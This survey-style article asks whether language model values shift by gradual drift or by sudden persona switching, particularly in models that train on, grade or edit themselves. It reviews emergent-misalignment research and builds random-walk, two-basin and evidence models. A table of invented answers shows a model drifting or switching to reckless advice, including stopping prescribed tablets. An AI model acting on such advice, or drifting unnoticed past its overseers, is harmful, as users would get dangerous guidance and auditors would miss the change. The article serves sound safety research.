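# Discrete persona switching versus gradual drift in language model values

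## Background: personas, values and models that update themselves

A large language model is a neural network that continues text. Its behaviour depends on billions of numerical weights, which developers set by training. Further training can alter what the model recommends, what it refuses and the values it expresses. There are two main ideas about how this happens. One is that values shift slightly with every batch of new data. The other is that the network already contains many different characters, and enough training in one direction replaces the usual character with another. The question has become more pressing now that models produce some of their own training data, rewards and edits, because such a model can go through many rounds of change before a person looks at it.

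### How a model acquires a character

In pretraining, the first stage of training, an algorithm adjusts a network's weights so that the network more accurately predicts each next token (a word or part of a word) in a very large body of text. The result is a base model, which continues text rather than responding as an assistant would. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Lambert, 2026), a textbook on how developers train models after this stage, gives an example from Llama 3.1 405B Base, a large open model. Given the words "The president of the united states in 2006 was", the model names George W. Bush and then goes on to mention the governor of Florida, an online gambling law and the Gregorian calendar. Nothing in its training so far marks the text as a question from a person who wants an answer.

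Predicting human text well requires some model of the humans in it. Marks, Lindsey and Olah (2026), in *The Persona Selection Model*, illustrate this with a short story completed by a base model. In the story, a woman asks a former colleague to recommend her for a job that he secretly wants himself, and he writes her a lukewarm reference. Text like that is hard to produce without some representation of what each character wants. Marks and colleagues call the characters that a network learns to simulate *personas*. *Pretrained Persona Mixture Models and Tandem Models for Human Simulation* (2026) expresses the same idea in terms of probability. The training text comes from many speakers in many states of mind, and no label identifies them, so the network learns a mixture over speakers.

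A persona is a character that a language model can act out, with traits that show up together across many topics. *Synthetic Persona Pretraining* (Minder, Moskvoretskii and colleagues, 2026) defines it by what persists across one speaker's documents, such as traits, values and style. A person may write formally at work and casually to friends and still be one persona, because the persona and the situation together predict the behaviour. Some papers use the word more loosely. *LLM Persona Unlearning* (2026), for example, counts a tendency to agree with the user as a persona. The stricter sense is more useful here, because a claim that a model has switched persona is a claim that many traits changed at once.

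Post-training turns the base model into a product. Lambert divides it into three methods: training on example instructions and answers, training on human preferences between answers, and reinforcement learning on tasks whose answers a program can check. This produces the *assistant persona*, the helpful default character that users meet. Marks and colleagues treat each answer in the training data as evidence about what sort of character would give that answer. Training gives more weight to hypotheses about the character that fit the answer and less weight to the others.

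It is unclear how far this picture holds. Minder and colleagues describe the ordinary assistant as a patchwork of fragments from many speakers. If they are right, the border between the assistant and neighbouring personas may be blurred, which would make a clean switch harder to define. *From Simulation to Enaction* (2026) points out that post-training usually trains only the assistant's side of the dialogue, and finds that this training improves a model's ability to tell text it is producing as the assistant from text it is reading. The assistant may therefore have a special status among the characters a model can play. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models and employs Marks and colleagues, is unsure whether the account is complete and whether it will still hold under longer and more intensive post-training.

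For measurement, a model's *values* are the stable pattern of what it recommends, refuses and says it cares about. This definition leaves open whether anything in the network counts as a value in a deeper sense. In one dilemma that Minder and colleagues used, an AI system discovers fabricated results in the trial of a life-saving drug. Reporting them counts towards truthfulness, and hiding them to keep the drug available counts towards care. Because models sometimes decline to choose, the researchers compared the probabilities that each model assigned to the two options. Combining many such comparisons gives a ranking of sixteen values.

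### Fine-tuning, adapters, checkpoints and directions

*Fine-tuning* means training an existing model on additional data, usually a small and specialised set. It can adjust every weight, but researchers often train a *LoRA adapter* instead, which uses fewer computing resources. The adapter leaves the original weights frozen and adds a small trainable correction to them. It replaces a weight matrix W with W + s·BA, where B is a tall thin matrix, A is a short wide one and s is a fixed scale. The number of columns in B is the adapter's rank, which sets how many directions the adapter can change. For a 5,000 by 5,000 matrix, a rank-1 adapter trains 10,000 numbers instead of 25 million. A *checkpoint* is a saved copy of the model partway through training, and researchers can use a series of checkpoints to reconstruct how the model changed.

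Rao, Gong and colleagues (2026) used all of these in *An Emergent Mirage*. They fine-tuned the open model Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct on risky financial advice, with adapters of rank 1 and rank 32, and saved a checkpoint every five steps.

Activations are the numbers a network computes while it processes a text, a long vector at each layer. Unlike weights, they change with every input. To find a *persona direction*, researchers take the average activations over answers that show a trait and subtract the average over answers that lack it. *Steering* adds a multiple of this direction to the activations while the model runs. Lu, Gallagher and colleagues (2026), in *The Assistant Axis*, applied the method to 275 roles, from *consultant* to *ghost*, in three open models. The main axis of variation had fantastical characters at one end and the default assistant close to the other. In the one model family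 whose base model they could examine, nearly the same axes were present before post-training. Lu and colleagues conclude that post-training places a model in one region of this space but ties it there only loosely. They use "persona drift" to mean movement within a single conversation, while the weights stay fixed, which is different from the gradual drift in values discussed below.

### Ways for a model to update itself

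A *self-update* is a change a model makes to its own weights, prompt or memory, using data, rewards or edits it produces itself. In *Safety in Self-Evolving LLM Agent Systems*, Lin, Deng and colleagues (2026) use a stricter definition for the systems they study: some signal must steer the changes towards better performance, the changes must outlast the session, and the system must decide for itself when to make them.

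The simplest way for a model to update itself is to fine-tune on data it generated. The model writes answers, a filter selects some of them, and the model trains on those. If the model also does the filtering, its current standards determine what the updated model learns from.

In reinforcement learning, the model receives a numerical reward for each answer, and training makes high-scoring answers more likely. The model itself can also supply the reward. *Can Large Reasoning Models Self-Train?* (2025) uses a majority vote among a model's own answers to decide which answer is correct.

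A model can also edit its weights directly. In *Language Models Can Rewrite Their Own Weights*, Fan, He and colleagues (2026) gave Qwen3.5 27B a programming session in which it could read and overwrite its weights but could not run any training algorithm. In eight sessions on mathematics problems, it submitted three edits and withdrew the rest. The best edit raised accuracy on 490 unseen problems by 6.6 points. A 9-billion-parameter model of the same family submitted an edit that reduced its accuracy from 47.5 percent to zero. Every session began from the original weights, so edits did not build on one another across sessions. The experiments measured accuracy, so they do not show how such edits affect values.

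Finally, a model can leave its weights alone and rewrite the text that conditions it, either its memory files or its system prompt (the standing instructions placed before every conversation). In *When LLMs Modify Themselves*, Stroganov (2026) let six models revise their system prompts in a loop. Lin and colleagues stress that text changes are reversible and that weight changes cannot be rolled back precisely. A developer with an old checkpoint can restore the whole model, but it is hard to remove one bad lesson and keep the good ones learned since.

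### One model, one hundred updates

Suppose a model answers customers' questions about money. After each round, it grades its own answers and trains on the ones it judges acceptable. Each round, it approves slightly worse advice than in the round before. What happens to the model's values?

In *gradual drift*, a model's values change in many small steps and pass through every intermediate state. In *persona switching*, one coherent persona replaces another, with little time spent in between. The invented answers below show the difference for two questions. In the first, a customer who has saved $20,000 for a house deposit due in two years asks where to put the money. In the second, a customer who feels fine asks about stopping prescribed blood-pressure tablets, a subject that never appears in the training rounds.

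| | Update 1 | Update 50 | Update 100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Drift, savings | An insured savings account | Half in savings, half in a broad share fund, with a brief warning | Nearly all in one technology fund, with no warning |
| Drift, tablets | Speak to your doctor first | Speak to your doctor at some point | Try a week without and see |
| Switching, savings | An insured savings account | A savings account, with perhaps a little in a share fund | Borrow as much again and buy a single cryptocurrency |
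| Switching, tablets | Speak to your doctor first | Speak to your doctor first | Stop today; doctors are too cautious |

At update 50, the drifting model is halfway to its final state. The switching model still appears unchanged after fifty rounds of worsening advice, so an auditor who extrapolated from its behavior would forecast a mild problem at update 100. The tablets illustrate a separate difference, which is whether the change spreads beyond finance. Drift, as defined, may stay within finance or spread, but a switch has to reach medicine because a persona's traits change together.

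Experiments give some support to the switching rows. *Emergent misalignment* is broadly harmful behaviour that appears after fine-tuning on a narrow set of bad examples. In *Training large language models on narrow tasks can lead to broad misalignment*, Betley, Warncke and colleagues (2026) describe it in models they trained to write insecure code. Rao and colleagues' financial data are closer to the example, although another model wrote the risky advice, and the advice did not get worse from round to round.

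### Where a change can be abrupt

Whether a change counts as sudden depends on what one measures. There are at least four options: the weights, the activations, the probability of a given answer, and a score that compares answers with a threshold. The same change can look sudden by one measure and gradual by another, and much of the dispute about switching and drift depends on which measure a study reports.

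A model's answers can change quickly over a short stretch of training even when its weights and activations change at a steady rate. If p is the probability that the model gives a reckless answer, then p must stay between 0 and 1, but its log-odds, log(p/(1−p)), can take any value. Suppose that each update moves the weights and activations by the same small amount, and that this adds 0.2 to the log-odds, starting from −10. At update 1, the probability of a reckless answer is less than one in ten thousand. It reaches 10 percent at update 39, 50 percent at update 50 and 90 percent at update 61. Most of the change in p therefore falls within 22 of the 100 updates.

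Real models show this curve when researchers steer their activations. Bigelow, Wurgaft and colleagues (2025), in *Belief Dynamics Reveal the Dual Nature of In-Context Learning and Activation Steering*, asked Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct yes-or-no questions about whether it would say statements that fit personas such as a psychopath or a narcissist. As they steered the model further towards a persona, the log-odds of the matching answer rose roughly in a straight line, and its probability followed an S-shaped curve. Near the middle of the curve, a slight increase in steering changed most of the answers. Under simplifying assumptions, *Towards Understanding Steering Strength* (2026) derives the related result that steering with strength α reweights each token's probability by a factor exp(αM), where M measures how much more likely the token is after texts that show the concept than after texts that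 lack it. The pattern breaks down when steering is very strong, and in some models, including phi-4-mini-instruct, Bigelow and colleagues saw no clear effect of steering. The models' weights stayed fixed, so the experiment supports the link from activations to answers but doesn't show how training moves the activations.

Measuring misalignment with a threshold can make gradual drift look like a sudden switch. Rao and colleagues asked eight harmless questions, sampled fifty answers to each, and had another model score every answer from 0 to 100 for alignment and for coherence. They counted an answer as misaligned if it scored below 30 for alignment and above 50 for coherence. The share of such answers is the *misalignment rate*. Suppose the drifting model in the example starts with an average alignment score of 75 and loses half a point per update, and all its answers are coherent and score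 within two points of the average for alignment. The misalignment rate stays at zero through update 86 and is 100 percent from update 95 on. Betley and colleagues guarded against this problem by also tracking the log-probability of misaligned choices, a finer measure than counting sampled answers.

Rao and colleagues tracked their rank-1 adapter through weight space and found a sharp turn near step 200 in the first round of training on risky advice. They no longer saw it in later rounds, and across training such turns did not consistently match the rate of misaligned answers. A sharp turn in the weights is therefore weak evidence on its own that the model's character has changed.

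Distinct personas can also replace one another slowly. If a model is a mixture over characters, its answers follow (1−w)·p₁ + w·p₂, where p₁ is the careful adviser's distribution of answers, p₂ is the reckless adviser's, and w is the reckless adviser's share. Training could raise w by one percentage point per update, so a complete change from the careful adviser to the reckless one would take a hundred updates. Each answer along the way would still come entirely from one character or the other. This case fits neither definition neatly, because the characters are discrete but the transition is slow.

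The misalignment rate is also easy to misread. If a mixed model has two separate characters, with careful answers scoring 75 for alignment and reckless ones 25, its average score falls by half a point per update, just as the drifting model's does, while its misalignment rate climbs evenly from 0 to 100 percent. The rate therefore looks gradual for the mixed model and sudden for the drifting one. Individual scores do distinguish the two models. At update 50, the drifting model's scores cluster around 50, while the mixed model's fall into two groups, at 75 and 25.

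## Mathematical models of gradual drift and sudden switching

One training run rarely shows whether a language model's values drifted or switched. Repeating the run with different random seeds (numbers that set random details such as the order of the data) helps, because drift and switching produce different patterns across the resulting copies. The three mathematical models below describe these patterns precisely. They come from probability theory and physics, and their parameter values are illustrative, not estimates for any language model. In the random-walk and two-basin models, x is a language model's position on a single scale, such as how reckless its financial advice is.

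### Random walks, with and without a pull

Suppose each update moves x by a steady push c plus a random amount:

xₙ₊₁ = xₙ + c + σεₙ

Here each εₙ is an independent random number with mean 0 and standard deviation 1, and σ sets the size of the random step. If every copy starts at 0, then after n updates the copies have mean cn and standard deviation σ√n. The spread grows more slowly than n because random steps in opposite directions partly cancel.

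With σ = 0.1 and no push, the spread after 100 updates is 0.1 × √100 = 1. About two thirds of the copies lie between −1 and 1, and the average has not moved. A push of c = 0.01, a tenth of the random step, moves the average by 0.25 after 25 updates. The spread is then 0.5, so the push would be hard to detect in a single run. After 100 updates the average and the spread are both 1, and after 400 the average is 4 and the spread is 2. A small, consistent bias in how a model grades its own answers could behave this way, with an effect that is hard to see at first but eventually exceeds the random variation.

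Developers can add a pull back to the centre, for instance by mixing original training examples into every round. The equation becomes

xₙ₊₁ = (1 − k)xₙ + c + σεₙ

where k is the fraction of the distance from the centre that each update removes. With k = 0.1 the spread levels off at σ/√(k(2 − k)), or about 0.23, however long the updates continue. The push now moves the average only to c/k = 0.1, where push and pull balance. After 400 updates, then, the same bias has moved the average by 4 without the pull and by 0.1 with it.

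In both versions the copies form a single hump around their average, and every copy passes through the intermediate values. Reversing the push for as many updates as it lasted returns the free walk's average to 0, but the spread keeps growing. Without a push, doubling the distance to some unacceptable level roughly quadruples the median time a copy takes to reach it, while with a strong push the median time roughly doubles. The equation produces no jumps in x, but a score with a cut-off can make this gradual movement look like one.

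### A landscape with two basins

A switch needs at least two resting states. The simplest landscape that has them is

V(x) = x⁴/4 − x²/2 − hx

Think of V as height and of the language model as a ball that rolls downhill while noise shakes it:

dx/dt = x − x³ + h + √(2D)·ξ(t)

The term ξ(t) is random noise, D is its strength and h is a steady push. When h is 0, the valleys lie at x = −1 (the careful adviser) and x = +1 (the reckless one), with a ridge at 0 between them. Each valley is the basin of an attractor at its bottom, to which x returns after a small disturbance. A unit of time stands for some fixed number of updates.

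Noise alone can eventually carry the ball over the ridge. Berglund (2011), in *Kramers' law*, reviews the standard formula for the average wait. In one dimension it is

2π/√(V″(valley)·|V″(ridge)|) × exp(ΔV/D)

where V″ is the curvature and ΔV the height of the ridge above the valley. For this landscape the curvatures are 2 and −1 and the height is 1/4. The escape rate, one divided by the wait, is therefore about 0.225 exp(−1/(4D)). At D = 0.05 the average wait is about 660 time units. Halving D to 0.025 lengthens it to about 98,000, an increase of nearly 150-fold. The formula is accurate when the barrier is much larger than D, a condition that *Entropic stochastic resonance* (2009) states explicitly. In these two cases it is five and ten times as large.

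Once past the ridge, the ball rolls from 0.1 to 0.9 in about three time units, even without noise. A copy therefore spends hundreds of time units near the careful adviser and very few in between, which matches the definition of persona switching. If larger batches of data reduced the noise in each self-update, the risk of a switch would fall by a much larger proportion than the noise.

The waits vary widely and, for small noise, follow an exponential distribution. Berglund explains this by treating the process as a long series of nearly independent attempts to escape. At D = 0.05, about 10 of 100 copies would leave the careful basin within the first 70 time units, and about 37 would still be there at 660. The expected remaining wait for those 37 would be the same as at the start. A long period without a switch is evidence that the escape rate is low, but it does not show whether a switch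 is about to happen.

A steady push, by contrast, can remove the basin altogether. As h rises slowly from 0, the careful resting point moves from −1 to −0.88 at h = 0.2 and to −0.79 at h = 0.3. At h = 0.385 it reaches −0.58, where valley and ridge merge and disappear. A tiny further increase sends the ball to the only valley left, at 1.15, so x moves by 1.73 after changing by only 0.42 during the whole build-up. *Tipping Points and Cascading Transitions* (Fang, Wang and colleagues, 2025), a review of abrupt change in the climate, derives the same threshold, 2√3/9, from the same cubic equation.

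Removing the push does not undo the change, because the reckless basin still exists at h = 0 and the ball settles there, at +1. To bring the ball back, a developer has to push the other way until h reaches −0.385, where the reckless basin disappears. This dependence on history is called hysteresis. If a self-updating model behaved this way, correcting the biased grader that caused the change would leave the reckless adviser in place. Noise would eventually carry the ball back over the ridge, but at D = 0.025 that takes another 98,000 time units on average.

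Push and noise can also combine. With D = 0.025, a push of 0.2, about half the critical value, lowers the ridge and cuts the average wait for a jump from 98,000 time units to roughly 150. If the push grows slowly, most copies will jump before it reaches 0.385. *Ruelle–Pollicott Theory for Metastable Systems* (2026) lists further routes between basins, two of which could matter for self-updates. A single large shock can carry a system across, as one badly chosen weight edit might. A system can also cross when conditions change too fast for it to follow its resting state, even if a slower change of the same size would be safe. This second effect cannot occur in the landscape above, because no value of h moves the ridge past a place where the careful adviser could have been resting.

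#### Warning signs before a jump

Near the threshold the basin flattens, so x takes longer to recover from each disturbance. Fang and colleagues call this *critical slowing down*. In this landscape, the recovery rate at the resting point is 3x² − 1, which falls from 2 at h = 0 to 0.86 at h = 0.3 and 0.19 at h = 0.38. An observer would see larger fluctuations, and each measurement would look more like the one before it.

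The signal comes late, however. At h = 0.3, more than three quarters of the way to the threshold, recovery is still almost half as fast as at the start. *Early Warning Signals Can Vanish or Amplify* (2026) shows that the usual indicators may appear only very close to the threshold, even when the tipping mechanism is unchanged. The same paper notes that measuring the indicators takes time and that the wait for a noise-driven jump shortens as the threshold approaches, so the jump may happen before the measurement is finished.

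A jump driven purely by noise may not give this warning, because the basin keeps its shape. Fang and colleagues suggest looking instead for lopsided fluctuations or for *flickering*, in which a system moves back and forth between its two states. In a language model, flickering might appear as an occasional checkpoint that answers like the reckless character, followed by a return to normal. *Ruelle–Pollicott Theory for Metastable Systems* notes that some kinds of noise produce apparent slowing down by themselves, so the warning can also be a false alarm.

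#### Do language models have basins?

The evidence for basins in language models is indirect. Soligo et al. (2026), in *Emergent Misalignment Is Easy, Narrow Misalignment Is Hard*, compared a model that became broadly harmful with one that extra training constraints had kept harmful only in a narrow field. The broadly harmful model fitted the training data better and was more robust to disturbances, as a deeper and wider basin would be. *Shared Parameter Subspaces and Cross-Task Linearity in Emergently Misaligned Behavior* reports that blends of models trained on different narrow tasks stay harmful throughout, which suggests that the models occupy one connected region. Neither paper locates a ridge between the helpful assistant and the harmful character.

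In *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace*, Nadaf (2026) moved the weights of Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct along persona-related directions and found that a measure of loss rose in a bowl shape, with total curvature about seven times that along comparable random directions. This is consistent with the assistant sitting in a basin, but curvature around one resting point cannot show whether another exists. All of Nadaf's measurements come from one model.

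### Evidence about an author

The third model treats training examples as evidence about who wrote them and does not use a landscape. It expresses mathematically the idea in *The Persona Selection Model* that training favours characters that would have given the trained answers.

Suppose that the language model initially gives odds of 1 to 999 that its answers come from a careless author rather than a careful one. Each bad example is slightly more likely to come from the careless author and multiplies the odds by 1.02. After n examples, the persona's probability p satisfies

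log(p/(1 − p)) = log(1/999) + n·log(1.02)

The log-odds rise steadily, so p again follows an S-shaped curve. It passes 10 percent near example 238, 50 percent near example 349 and 90 percent near example 460.

| Examples seen | 0 | 100 | 200 | 300 | 400 | 500 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Probability of the careless author | 0.1% | 0.7% | 5% | 28% | 73% | 95% |

The change can be called sudden only relative to the interval between measurements. With checkpoints 500 examples apart, a researcher would see 0.1 percent and then 95 percent, and would probably report a jump. With checkpoints 25 examples apart, nine of them fall between 10 and 90 percent and no step exceeds about 12 percentage points, so the same change looks gradual.

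The starting odds affect when the character's probability rises, while the strength of the evidence in each example also determines how quickly it rises. Starting at 1 to 999,999 would delay the midpoint from example 349 to about example 698, but the rise from 10 to 90 percent would still take 222 examples. If each example doubled the odds instead, that rise would take about six. A character that starts out very unlikely can therefore take over quickly if each example is strong enough evidence for it.

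Good examples reverse the process. If each divides the odds by 1.02, then 460 of them cancel 460 bad ones, so there is no hysteresis. But after 2,000 bad examples, it takes about 1,650 good ones to bring the probability of the careless author down to 50 percent, and most of those have no visible effect on the answers. 2,000 good examples restore the starting odds, though an observer might mistake the delay for hysteresis. The arithmetic assumes that the examples come from outside the model, which isn't true when a model writes its own training data and so influences the next batch of evidence.

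#### What the persona selection model claims

Marks and colleagues state the theory in words and give no values for the odds. They recommend predicting a trained system's behavior by asking what the assistant, as the model now represents it, would do.

Their evidence includes results from fine-tuning. A model trained to use archaic bird names may then claim that the United States has 38 states, as if it were living in the nineteenth century. Changing what a training example implies about its author also changes the result. Training on insecure code can lead to broadly harmful behavior, but this effect disappears when the user's prompt in the training examples explicitly asks for such code. In the equation above, the request would lower the multiplier from 1.02 to about 1, since a helpful author would also write insecure code when asked.

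In this theory, post-training leaves a distribution over versions of the assistant, not necessarily one coherent character. The conversation supplies further evidence, so the same weights can produce different versions in different contexts. The theory also does not predict which harmful character will dominate. Insecure code could come from a malicious person, a saboteur or someone sarcastic, and if all three explain the examples equally well, more of the same examples leave their relative odds unchanged. *Characterizing the Consistency of the Emergent Misalignment Persona* (2026) points out that the theory does not predict how coherent the resulting persona will be, or whether it fully explains the model's behaviour. The theory therefore does not by itself imply persona switching as defined here.

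Marks and colleagues also discuss a stricter version, in which fine-tuning only reweights hypotheses the model already holds. They consider this too strong. In one test, Claude Sonnet 4.5 continues the text of a user who tosses a coin to decide whether to give it a harmless probability problem or ask for help poisoning a water supply. It gave the result leading to the harmless task 88 percent of the time and the other result 1 percent. Across many variants, the base model usually gave each side about 50 percent. If the model merely predicted text while playing the assistant, its predictions for the coin should not favour the assistant's preferences, although Marks and colleagues suggest that the assistant's traits may also affect other text the model produces. They also warn that researchers may find features inherited from pre-training easier to interpret than features learned later, which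 would bias the evidence towards their theory.

#### How far the arithmetic holds

Its closest numerical test involved examples in a prompt rather than fine-tuning. Bigelow and colleagues showed Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct up to 128 answers typical of a persona and fitted

log-odds = a·m + b + γN^(1−α)

where m is the strength of steering, b the starting log-odds, N the number of examples, and a, γ and α are fitted constants. The formula predicted held-out behaviour closely, with an average correlation of 0.98, and its predicted crossing points had a correlation of 0.97 with the observed ones. The exponent means that later examples add less evidence than earlier ones. If the careless-author example used α = 0.25 and kept the same multiplier for the first example, the midpoint would move from example 349 to about 2,455, and the rise from 10 to 90 percent would take about 2,075 examples instead of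 222. Whether fine-tuning follows such a law, and with what exponent, is a separate empirical question.

The S-shape also depends on the characters being distinct. Suppose instead that carelessness varies continuously among authors, starting at 0 for the assistant, and that the training data come from an author at 3. With a suitable bell-shaped prior, the estimated carelessness after n examples is 3n/(n + 100), which reaches 1.5 after 100 examples and 2.25 after 300. The estimate rises fastest at the start and has no tipping point. Evidence accumulation can therefore produce either gradual drift or a switch, depending on whether the model's personas blend into one another or are separate.

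### The accumulation account

A rival explanation is that harm spreads because different behaviours share weights. Nadaf calls this the *accumulation* account, in contrast to the *inference* account, in which the model revises its estimate of the author. During training, gradient updates to the weights build up in directions that help with the narrow task. Some of those directions also control unrelated behaviour, which changes as a by-product.

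For small steps, the change in an unrelated behaviour B is approximately

ΔB ≈ η(g_B · u)

where u is the direction of the weight update, η its size, and g_B the direction that would raise B fastest. Suppose that training on bad financial advice raises the log-odds of reckless financial answers by 0.2 per step. If the direction for reckless medical answers is equally long and has an overlap (cosine) of 0.2 with the financial one, its log-odds rise by 0.04 per step. Start both at −5, where the probability is 0.7 percent. After 25 steps, reckless financial answers reach 50 percent and reckless medical ones only 1.8 percent. Each topic is then a random walk with its own push. A single persona variable would instead tend to move both topics together.

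In *Emergent Misalignment Is Not Magical*, Li, Dai and colleagues (2026) found such a gradient across topics. They fine-tuned open models on insecure code or on bad medical, financial or sports advice, in twelve combinations, and scored the answers to 822 chatbot prompts for harmfulness. Prompts closer to the training data in the original model's activations tended to get more harmful answers after training, with an average rank correlation of −0.73 between distance and harmfulness. Switching the format between advice and code also lowered the misalignment rate, by 52.5 percent on average.

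Li and colleagues then compared four fine-tuned models with the same base models under a system prompt telling them to be evil. The average correlation was −0.75 after fine-tuning and −0.08 with the prompt, and they conclude that emergent misalignment is not a wholesale switch to an evil persona. However, the correlation with the prompt differed greatly between models. It was −0.66 in Olmo-3.1-32B-Instruct, almost the same as after fine-tuning, and +0.69 in Gemma-3-27B-it. The persona selection model also allows a character to appear more strongly in contexts that resemble its training. The result is therefore better evidence against one uniform switch than against persona selection in general.

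Studies also disagree about how widely the directions are shared. *Shared Parameter Subspaces and Cross-Task Linearity in Emergently Misaligned Behavior* found that fine-tuning on different narrow tasks changed the weights in similar directions. Li and colleagues compared directions in activations. In Olmo, they found a similarity of 0.77 between the directions for medical and financial advice, but −0.04 between those for medical advice and insecure code.

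The two accounts overlap if the shared direction is itself a persona direction, since gradients along it would then update the model's estimate of the author. Nadaf identifies three remaining differences: whether the link between narrow and broad behaviour exists before training, whether it survives when researchers block a particular set of directions, and what happens when a fixed amount of bad data covers more subjects. On the inference account, harm should spread further when the data covers more subjects, because bad advice in four fields is stronger evidence of a bad adviser than the same amount in one. On the accumulation account, the extra fields should dilute the effect. Researchers can test these predictions by intervening inside the network.

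### What each model predicts

The shape of one learning curve cannot distinguish these models, because evidence accumulation is also a random walk with a push, in log-odds. Suppose the evidence per example has a standard deviation of 0.1 in log-odds. By example 349, the log-odds of different copies have a standard deviation of 1.87, so about two thirds of the copies give the careless author a probability between 13 and 87 percent. The probabilities have two slight peaks, near 4 and 96 percent, although the log-odds have only one. Two peaks in the probabilities are therefore weak evidence for two basins. The evidence would be much stronger if the log-odds also had two peaks, with few copies between them for a long time.

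| | Random walk | Two basins, noise alone | Two basins, growing push | Evidence for distinct personas |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Spread across seeds | Grows as √n; levels off with a pull | Small within each basin; large once some copies cross | Small until copies start to cross, then briefly large | In probability, widest near the midpoint and small at both ends |
| Two-peaked outcomes | No | Yes, with few copies in between | Only while copies are crossing | Possible in probabilities near the midpoint, but not in log-odds |
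| Waiting times | Grow with the square of the distance, or in proportion to it under a strong push | Exponential, and very sensitive to noise | Depend mainly on how fast the push grows | Cluster around a point set by the starting odds and the evidence per example |
| Hysteresis | None on average | A return needs another rare escape | Yes; the push must reverse, not just stop | None; equal counter-evidence restores the odds, though answers may lag |
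| Warning signs | The movement itself | Often none; sometimes flickering or lopsided fluctuations | Slower recovery and larger fluctuations, often late | A steady rise in log-odds well before most answers change |

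## What theory predicts when a model trains on its own outputs

The push c and the random step size σ are inputs to the random-walk equation. When a model trains on its own answers, a short calculation gives both, and in the simplest case the push is zero.

### Training on unfiltered samples

Let p(x) be the probability that a model gives answer x to some question. Fine-tuning on x moves the weights along the gradient ∇log p(x), the direction that raises the log-probability of x fastest. If the model itself wrote x, then x turns up with probability p(x), and the average step is

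Σ p(x)·∇log p(x) = Σ p(x)·∇p(x)/p(x) = Σ ∇p(x) = ∇ Σ p(x) = ∇1 = 0

The probabilities of all possible answers add up to 1 whatever the weights are, so the gradient of their sum is zero. It follows that ∇log p(x), which statisticians call the score, averages to zero when x is sampled from the model. *Monte Carlo Gradient Estimation in Machine Learning* (2019) gives this as a standard property of the score.

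If a model gives a reckless answer 10 percent of the time and a careful one 90 percent of the time, training on a reckless sample raises the log-odds of recklessness by 0.9 times the learning rate, and training on a careful sample lowers them by 0.1 times the learning rate. Careful samples are nine times as common, so these changes cancel on average, but a single batch can still leave a net change. If 13 answers out of 100 are reckless, the average change per sample is 0.13 − 0.10 = 0.03 times the learning rate, which is a typical size for a batch of 100. Over many batches, the log-odds follow a random walk with no preferred direction.

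The cancellation requires samples from exactly the model's own distribution and a loss based on the probability of the complete answer (Li, Chen and colleagues, 2026, *Sleeping Secrets*). Ordinary practice often breaks both conditions. For example, averaging the loss over the tokens in each answer gives the answer a weight of 1/length, so the expected step favours shorter answers.

Developers also often sample at a temperature below 1, which makes likely answers more likely. For a choice between two answers, a temperature of 0.8 multiplies the log-odds by 1.25. The model in the example would then produce reckless answers 6 percent of the time instead of 10. If training matched each new batch exactly, five rounds would reduce the share to about 0.1 percent. A model that started at 90 percent reckless would instead rise to about 99.9 percent. *Embarrassingly Simple Self-Distillation Improves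 Code Generation* (2026) used this effect deliberately. The model became better at coding after training on its own programs, which were sampled at a shifted temperature without the least likely tokens and were never checked to see whether they worked.

### What a filter adds

Now suppose that a grader keeps answer x with probability w(x). The acceptance rate is Z = Σ p(x)w(x), and the accepted answers follow the distribution p(x)w(x)/Z. The average step over accepted answers is

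Σ (p(x)w(x)/Z)·∇log p(x) = (1/Z)·Σ w(x)∇p(x) = ∇Z/Z = ∇log Z

Training therefore performs gradient ascent on the logarithm of the acceptance rate, Z. *Maximum Likelihood Reinforcement Learning* (2026) proves this for graders that accept every correct answer and reject every wrong one. The filter adds the push that was missing before, towards whatever the grader accepts more often, including things its designer never meant to reward. A filter that keeps a random 70 percent of answers adds no push, because Z is 0.7 for any weights. It only leaves fewer samples, which makes the updates noisier.

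A grader's weak preference can produce a large change over many rounds. Suppose the grader accepts 66 percent of reckless answers and 60 percent of careful ones, and that training matches the accepted answers exactly. The odds of a reckless answer then grow by a factor of 1.1 per round. Starting from 1 percent, the share of reckless answers follows the same S-shaped curve as in the evidence model, reaching 50 percent after about 48 rounds and 90 percent after 71. If each round takes only one small gradient step, the start is much slower. The push on the log-odds is roughly proportional to p(1 − p), where p is the share of reckless answers. It is about 24 times weaker at 1 percent than at 50 percent, because filtering changes the mix very little when nearly all the answers are alike.

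*Self-Consuming Generative Models with Curated Data Provably Optimize Human Preferences* (Ferbach, Bertrand and colleagues, 2024) derives the general version. In its setup, users see K outputs and pick one, with probability proportional to eʳ for an output of reward r. Each round raises the average of eʳ by at least an amount proportional to its variance. Over successive rounds the variance shrinks to zero, leaving only the highest-reward outputs that the original model could produce. When K is large, t rounds have the same effect as a single run of reinforcement learning in which the penalty for moving away from the original model has strength 1/t, so a hundred rounds of mild selection can change the model as much as one run with a very weak penalty.

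These results assume a fixed grader. If the model grades its own answers, w changes along with the weights. Suppose the grader gives higher scores to answers from whichever persona currently dominates the model. Training on the selected answers then strengthens that persona, so a mostly careful model becomes more careful and a mostly reckless one more reckless. The midpoint is unstable, like the ridge in the two-basin landscape. Low-temperature sampling and majority voting among a model's own answers have the same effect.

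Wei, Xie and colleagues (2026), in *Self-Consuming Generative Models with Co-Evolving Human Preferences*, prove a related result for users whose tastes shift towards the outputs they see. With no outside data, the system ends up producing a single output, and an early advantage determines which one. Self-grading of this kind would protect a careful model from small disturbances, but it would also keep a reckless model reckless.

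### Two personas and a finite sample

Without a filter, the noise alone can eventually remove a persona. Suppose a model has a careful and a reckless persona, and each answer comes from the reckless one with probability p. In every round the model writes n answers, and training sets p to the share that are reckless. This is the Wright–Fisher model of population genetics, in which each generation consists of copies of randomly chosen members of the one before. *Drift and selection in LLM text ecosystems* (2026) proves that the match is exact for the simplest kind of language model, which only records how often each word occurs.

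The new share has mean p and variance p(1 − p)/n. If a batch happens to contain only careful answers or only reckless ones, p becomes 0 or 1 and stays there. Every copy eventually reaches one of these two values. Because the expected share never changes, the chance of ending at 1 equals the starting share. Of 1,000 copies that start at 10 percent, about 100 end up entirely reckless and 900 entirely careful.

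The expected value of p(1 − p), which measures how mixed a copy still is, is multiplied by 1 − 1/n each round. With n = 1,000, it halves in about 693 rounds. A copy that starts at 50 percent takes about 1,390 rounds on average to reach 0 or 100 percent, and one that starts at 1 percent takes about 110. With ten times as many samples, the process is ten times slower. *Rate of Model Collapse in Recursive Training* (2024) finds that the delay is also proportional to the number of samples when each round refits a Poisson distribution, a standard model for counts.

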